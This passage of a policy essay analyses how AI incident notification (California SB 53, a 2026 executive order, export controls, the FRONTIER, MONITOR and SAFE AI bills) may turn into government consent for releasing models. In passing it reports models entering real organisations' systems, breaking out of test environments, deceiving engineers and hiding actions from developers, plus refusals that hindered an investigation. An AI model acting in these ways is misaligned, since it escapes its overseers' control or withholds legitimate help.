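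If the legislature adopts these recommendations, California will have gone from an information-only regime to one with emergency orders in about two years. That would support the view that notification is a first step. But Californians learned of the best-known incidents from the companies, outside researchers and the press, so the same incidents could have led to the same recommendations without SB 53. Even OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for a stronger version in August, though an expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help the company by hindering its competitors.

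The confidential reports may still have helped. The Office of Emergency Services advised on the November recommendations, and its staff could have drawn on the reports. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts involved, had proposed a national registry of AI models. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and they want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

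OpenAI's public disclosure of the Hugging Face attack helped uncover other incidents. After the announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the search was a response to OpenAI's incident. Supporters of a registry hope that officials will compare companies' reports and prompt this kind of check, but Anthropic did this one without officials' involvement. A confidential report would have had the same effect only if officials had recognised its importance and alerted other companies.

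Voluntary disclosure also had limits. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only for the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents would not have had to accept those terms.

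### What Washington received

The federal reporting duty of 2023 did not last long enough to be a fair test. The Commerce Department surveyed companies in a pilot in early 2024 but never finished its rule for regular reports. The Defense Production Act generally keeps answers to such surveys confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge what officials learned.

The government's voluntary arrangements for testing outlasted the duty. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as a point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. In August 2026 OpenAI told the California hearing that it was sharing lessons from the Hugging Face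 attack with CAISI and its British counterpart.

More information did not necessarily make the government easier to deal with. According to Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, companies and policy groups were complaining in July 2026 that federal assessments of new models were opaque, and civilian and intelligence agencies did not seem to be coordinating their work.

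### Expertise without a notification law

The British government set up what became the AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The following year, Congress let its American counterpart spend up to $10 million. This gap probably largely explains why the British institute became more admired.

Britain's institute gets access to new models because companies agree to provide it, so a regulator evidently doesn't need a reporting law to test models itself. The institute published its own evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system. Officials who test a model themselves can learn things that a company's summary would leave out, and they get better at testing.

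A reporting law is also not sufficient, because it does not supply the specialists needed to interpret the reports. California has had such a law for almost a year, but at the August hearing, Thomas McClellan of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks described a shortage of qualified people as one of the biggest problems for state and local governments. *Trust but Verify* offers a small sample of where specialists go, since six of its contributors had changed jobs by the time it appeared. One joined the California emergency office, two joined AI companies (Anthropic and OpenAI), two joined the funder Coefficient Giving, and one went to a research institute. The move to the state office slightly favours the claim that reporting work draws in experts, but the AI companies attracted twice as many.

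The EU's AI Office employed more than 125 people in 2025, though many worked on matters other than frontier models. If a company's voluntary answers are insufficient, the office has the legal power to demand more information, which the British institute lacks.

Depending on companies' goodwill may also affect what officials hear. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation (Ep. 121)* (2021), Carpenter says that American financial regulators held hundreds of meetings before proposing a rule on risky trading by banks, roughly 90% of them with large banks, their law firms and their trade associations. An AI institute that needs companies' permission to see their models could end up with a similarly narrow circle of advisers, and it might hesitate to publish findings that would lead a company to deny it access to the next model.

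Testing and reporting also reveal different things. The British institute can measure how well a model attacks a computer network, but it won't learn that a company plans a much larger training run in March, or that an earlier version of the model deceived the company's engineers, unless someone tells it. The case for a notification law is therefore strongest where the law supplements a well-funded testing body, but most of the American laws are in states that don't have one.

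### How to tell whether a report mattered

Eleven months may be too soon to judge SB 53. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham warns that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer. The American financial reporting laws of the 1930s at first left out railroads and banks and did not produce standardised reports. The laws improved as investors, accountants and auditors came to rely on them, and as Congress responded to later crises. AI reporting could improve the same way, though models may change too quickly for a process that takes decades.

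Good evidence that officials had learned from a report would be a record of what they intended to do before it arrived, what they learned from it that they could not have learned elsewhere, and what they did next. A count of reports, a larger staff, or a new law passed after a public accident would not show this. Suppose the Office of Emergency Services learned from a confidential summary on 3 March that a model had hidden its actions from its developer. If state agencies had planned to start using the model on 1 April, and an internal memo showed that they cancelled because of the summary, the report would have changed a decision. It would also count if officials had planned to warn the public about a model and concluded from a report that the warning was unnecessary.

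Merger agencies routinely produce this kind of evidence, because a filing may lead to a demand for documents, a settlement or a lawsuit, each with a date. California could do something similar in the summary due on 1 January by stating, for each anonymised incident, whether the office knew about it before the report and what it did afterwards.

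## The United States in 2026: from voluntary notice to government consent

On 2 June 2026 President Trump invited AI companies to show new models to the government before release. By 26 June OpenAI was keeping a model from the general public because the government had asked it to. Congress had passed no law in between. This is probably the best available test of whether notifying the government turns into needing its consent, although it is a single case and several things happened at once.

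### The order of 2 June

Trump made the invitation in Executive Order 14409. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, he had declined to sign a draft with a longer review period, which industry representatives had argued would slow product releases. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Most of the order deals with defending computer systems.

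*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for new models. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

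The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access. Officials could therefore comply with the 30-day limit and still ask a company to delay public release for months.

Trump also ruled out using the part of the order about new models as the legal basis for licensing. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials may still use other laws to require a licence, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue solely because it thought the government had breached section 3(c).

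The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, listed three ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The criteria are certainly narrow, since a model that could help design a virus but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered.

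On 5 June Trump also told the security agencies to work with industry to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models. The government wanted to use the products it was asking to inspect, which gave developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

### The export controls of 12 June

Before any framework existed, the Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to a letter five Democratic senators sent on 3 August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026).

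The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. According to the senators, it was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning someone had found a way around some of a model's safeguards. On 26 June the department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

This was formally an emergency order. It halted models already in use, and no notice under the June order had triggered it. But the partial restoration used the executive order's idea of trusted partners, so the voluntary and compulsory arrangements were beginning to merge.

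Members of both parties objected to the lack of explanation. Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Scott Franklin wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which legal powers the department had used, what technical evidence it had, and what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. They also worried that the action "may establish a precedent" for other developers, and a case involving OpenAI followed eight days later.

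### OpenAI waits for a green light

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said that "at their request" it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to release the model generally as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

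No law required OpenAI to wait, but it withheld the model from the public for those twelve days because the government had not responded. Silence from the government would have had the same effect under licensing.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests that the companies probably calculated that resisting would cost more than complying. Invented figures show how quickly that calculation could change. Suppose a two-week delay costs a company $60 million and a forced shutdown like Anthropic's would cost $500 million. The company should refuse the government's request only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 12%. In May, when nobody had used export controls against a model in this way, a company might have put the chance at 1% and refused. After 12 June, it might have put the chance at 20% and agreed to a polite request.

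One shutdown could lead to many voluntary delays without the government having to carry out its threat again. The public record would show only that companies chose to cooperate.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The secrecy covered more than the tests themselves. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified, but she argues that outsiders should be able to answer five questions:

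1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

She found no public answer to any of them. Roughly 100 organisations had early access to models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. The administration had also reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

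De Mooy answers the second question by proposing a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons. This would turn the practice back into something like an objection system. Export-control officials already publish numerical thresholds for computing hardware while keeping some of their methods secret, so she thinks AI officials could do the same.

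The secrecy also weakens the argument that notification leads to better regulation. Casper and colleagues expect reporting to lead to stronger rules only if the information persuades policymakers. Officials inside the process may be learning a great deal, but most members of Congress never see the test results.

### Was it licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amounted to one. The government was deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early, and when companies could sell them. The Center is partly worried about abuse. It points out that without public rules, an administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one.

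The charge fits GPT-5.6 better than it fits the Anthropic models, because OpenAI needed consent before a launch, whereas Anthropic lost permission after launching. One company's twelve-day wait is weak evidence of a system, but the practice seems to have lasted. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described required approval before release as the administration's current approach.

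The Center for American Progress also calls the June export controls a stark contradiction of the executive order. That is a fair political criticism, since companies had reason to read the order as a promise, but it is doubtful as a legal claim because the Commerce Department used a power that section 5 had expressly left unchanged. The administration can truthfully call its framework voluntary, though it has much less basis for saying that companies are free to ignore it.

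The five senators accepted that there might have been real security concerns. They asked what standards and legal authority applied, which officials were responsible and how to appeal. They also asked whether officials had told companies, formally or informally, to modify a model while raising the prospect of export controls if the companies refused. If so, the government was setting conditions on models as a licensing authority would, without having to write them down.

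They also argued that unpredictable restrictions help China. They wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer is a better example. The company had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models' refusals hindered the work. The senators suggested that American developers might be overcorrecting because they could not tell what the government wanted.

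Both the senators and the Center for American Progress wanted the government to keep the power to restrict a model. The senators asked for a public framework in statute. The Center for American Progress proposed a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

### What caused the shift

Supporters and opponents of notification could both cite these events as proof that early notice leads to government control. They could argue that officials who see models early learn what to worry about, companies get used to asking, and eventually no company launches a model without the government's go-ahead.

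The launch of GPT-5.6 gives this reading some support. Because OpenAI had previewed the model, officials knew about it in time to ask for a limited release. If they had first heard of it on launch day, they could only have asked or ordered OpenAI to withdraw it, as they had with Anthropic. Notice let them delay the release, which was less disruptive than a shutdown.

The dates are harder to reconcile with a gradual growth of habit. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after Trump's order and about two months before the framework. The voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 are more relevant. For about twenty months after the signing, no public case emerged of the government holding a model back. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, and within three months the government had restricted models from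 both companies.

The models' abilities had risen sharply while early access had existed throughout, which suggests that the rise in ability mattered more than early access. The Center for American Progress likewise traces the June order to Mythos. A commentary from LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, reports that Representative Lori Trahan said the Mythos announcement was why she supported a federal AI bill. She had learned of the danger from a company's public announcement, without needing a confidential report.

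Other differences complicate the comparison. The presidency changed hands in January 2025, and officials may have spent those twenty months learning how to test models. Without that experience, they might not have understood Mythos. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also bad, and the Defense Department had been fighting since February to have the company designated a supply chain risk. This hostility might explain why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, but it can't explain why the government restricted OpenAI at all.

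Most plausibly, hacking ability gave officials a reason to act and export controls gave them the means. Together, these would probably have led to the order of 12 June even without a notification regime. Delaying GPT-5.6 also required officials to know about the launch in advance.

If that is right, notice can turn into consent within weeks where the government already holds a serious power over the company and has recently used it. California's emergency office receives reports but has no comparable power, so a company would feel much less pressure to delay a model at the state's request. The European Commission's position is closer to the US federal government's, and if it ever orders a company to withdraw a model, other companies may start asking for its views before they launch.

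### An accord and a deadline

On 29 September the White House and leading AI companies reached another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI, which Londoño welcomed as a path toward self-regulation. Senate talks on legislation were faltering that week, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The talks concerned the draft that Stan had described two weeks earlier, which combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation on AI companies to take reasonable precautions.

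If the accord relieved the pressure for legislation, it did so only briefly. The companies made their promises in the same week that binding rules stalled, so a critic of notification might conclude that the accord took the place of those rules. But within ten weeks members of Congress had put forward three bills that were stronger than anything on offer in the summer.

The executive branch also kept adding requirements. On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Illinois, the strictest state, will not require outside audits until 2028, a year after the federal deadline. Congress has passed no law requiring them, so the number of companies that comply will show how far developers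 still follow official requests six months after the export controls.

### Warner's two bills

Senator Mark Warner's first attempt at a statute stayed close to the June order. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported in July that he would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory and safety incident reporting voluntary. Under the resulting Secure AI Act, developers would register their models and give the NSA access 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the bill would create an AI risk board at the government's standards institute, a testing facility at the NSA, and incident databases.

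The bill combines notification with a compulsory inspection. King & Spalding describes it as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, so it could cover a small but capable model. This avoids the problem of counting training operations, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model.

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass his later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which includes a 45-day wait before release. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner promised to continue, but he expected Congress to stay away until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Because one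 objection was enough to block the bill, the result is little evidence of how an ordinary vote would have gone.

### The FRONTIER Act in July

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He and his co-sponsor Franklin had signed the June letter about the export controls, and part of the bill seems to respond to that letter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as essentially a visibility bill that comes with "a big stick".

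The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* explains how information would reach someone with the power to use it:

1. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
2. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also join a public registry and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
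3. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire an independent verification organisation. The Under Secretary would license these organisations, and they could see unredacted records at any time.
4. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
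5. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The government would therefore license the inspectors but not the models. A company could proceed if neither the verifier nor the Secretary acted. The test for stepping in is also demanding. A verifier would judge whether the company had reduced the risks enough for a model's benefits to outweigh them. Even if the verifier decided it had not, the Secretary apparently could not use an emergency order to stop the release unless the danger was imminent.

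An emergency order would give a company protections that Anthropic did not have in June. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new findings. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

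If the Secretary had issued a provisional order on 12 June, it would have expired on 27 July at the latest. The actual controls lasted only until 30 June, so the bill would not necessarily have brought the models back sooner. It would mainly have helped Anthropic by giving it a stated reason for the order and somewhere to contest it.

Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is more than a third of daily revenue, so it would be much harder to treat as a business expense than the $100,000 minimum in Warner's July bill.

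The sponsors also wanted to stop officials from bypassing the new procedure, so the bill would make it the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But like SB 53, the bill counts an event as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Officials who cited a smaller risk, such as a jailbreak that would help foreign spies, could argue that export controls were still available. The clause might then fail to prevent a repeat of the episode that had troubled two of the sponsors.

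### The three bills of December

As of 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

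Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that amounts to full licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification. Schiff had signed the August letter that criticised the administration's opaque, case-by-case restrictions. His bill would keep the consent requirement and put it into law, which suggests that he objected more to how the June decisions were made than to the idea that government should decide.

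Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, though it is not a licensing bill in the same sense as MONITOR. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

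Beyond decisions about single models, the draft would let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing new models, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which a licensing authority that only approved releases could not do.

| Bill | How it builds on notification | Who decides | If the authority is silent | When a power to stop models would begin |
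|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure AI Act, July | Registry and compulsory NSA access | The developer | Release goes ahead | Never; the bill creates none |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Registry, incident reports and referrals from verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, in emergencies | Release goes ahead | No delay stated for emergency orders; key rules due within 180 days |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations by outside verifiers | The government may block a model | Release apparently goes ahead | Probably once the new regulator is working |
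| MONITOR Act, December | Approval replaces simple notice | The government | Release stays forbidden | Probably once the new regulator is working |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Incident reports and government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce | Release apparently goes ahead if the model has passed its tests | Almost at once for emergencies; 18 months for most other measures |

The starting dates could matter as much as the defaults. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 March 2027, most of its measures would take effect on 1 September 2028. A developer that finished a model every two months would release nine before then, and the government could stop them only with the emergency power. Under MONITOR, if the duty to get approval began before the new regulator and its verifiers were ready, every covered release would stop, including the harmless ones. Delaying the duty until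 they were ready would avoid this but leave a gap like the one in SAFE.

### What moved the sponsors

The FRONTIER Act's six-month expansion looks like the growth Belfield predicted, but reporting under a notification law can't explain it. The sponsors began in June with a discussion draft built around transparency, audits and security testing. They added emergency orders in July, and by December Trahan's version let the government block dangerous models. Throughout this period they were amending a proposal, and no federal office had received any reports under it.

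Public events better explain the shift toward government consent. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs talked about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer talked about recent incidents and expert warnings. Companies, victims and journalists had made most of those incidents public. The sponsors cited nothing that officials had learned from a confidential filing, though notification laws may have helped more modestly by giving the drafters tested wording for incident reports and safety frameworks.

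None of the bills had become law by 5 December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help Schiff and Trahan get hearings. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, an account of the June draft, noted that neither Trahan nor Obernolte held a leadership post on their House committee. A bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three. Until one of them passes, a company with a new frontier model faces a federal review whose rules are not public.
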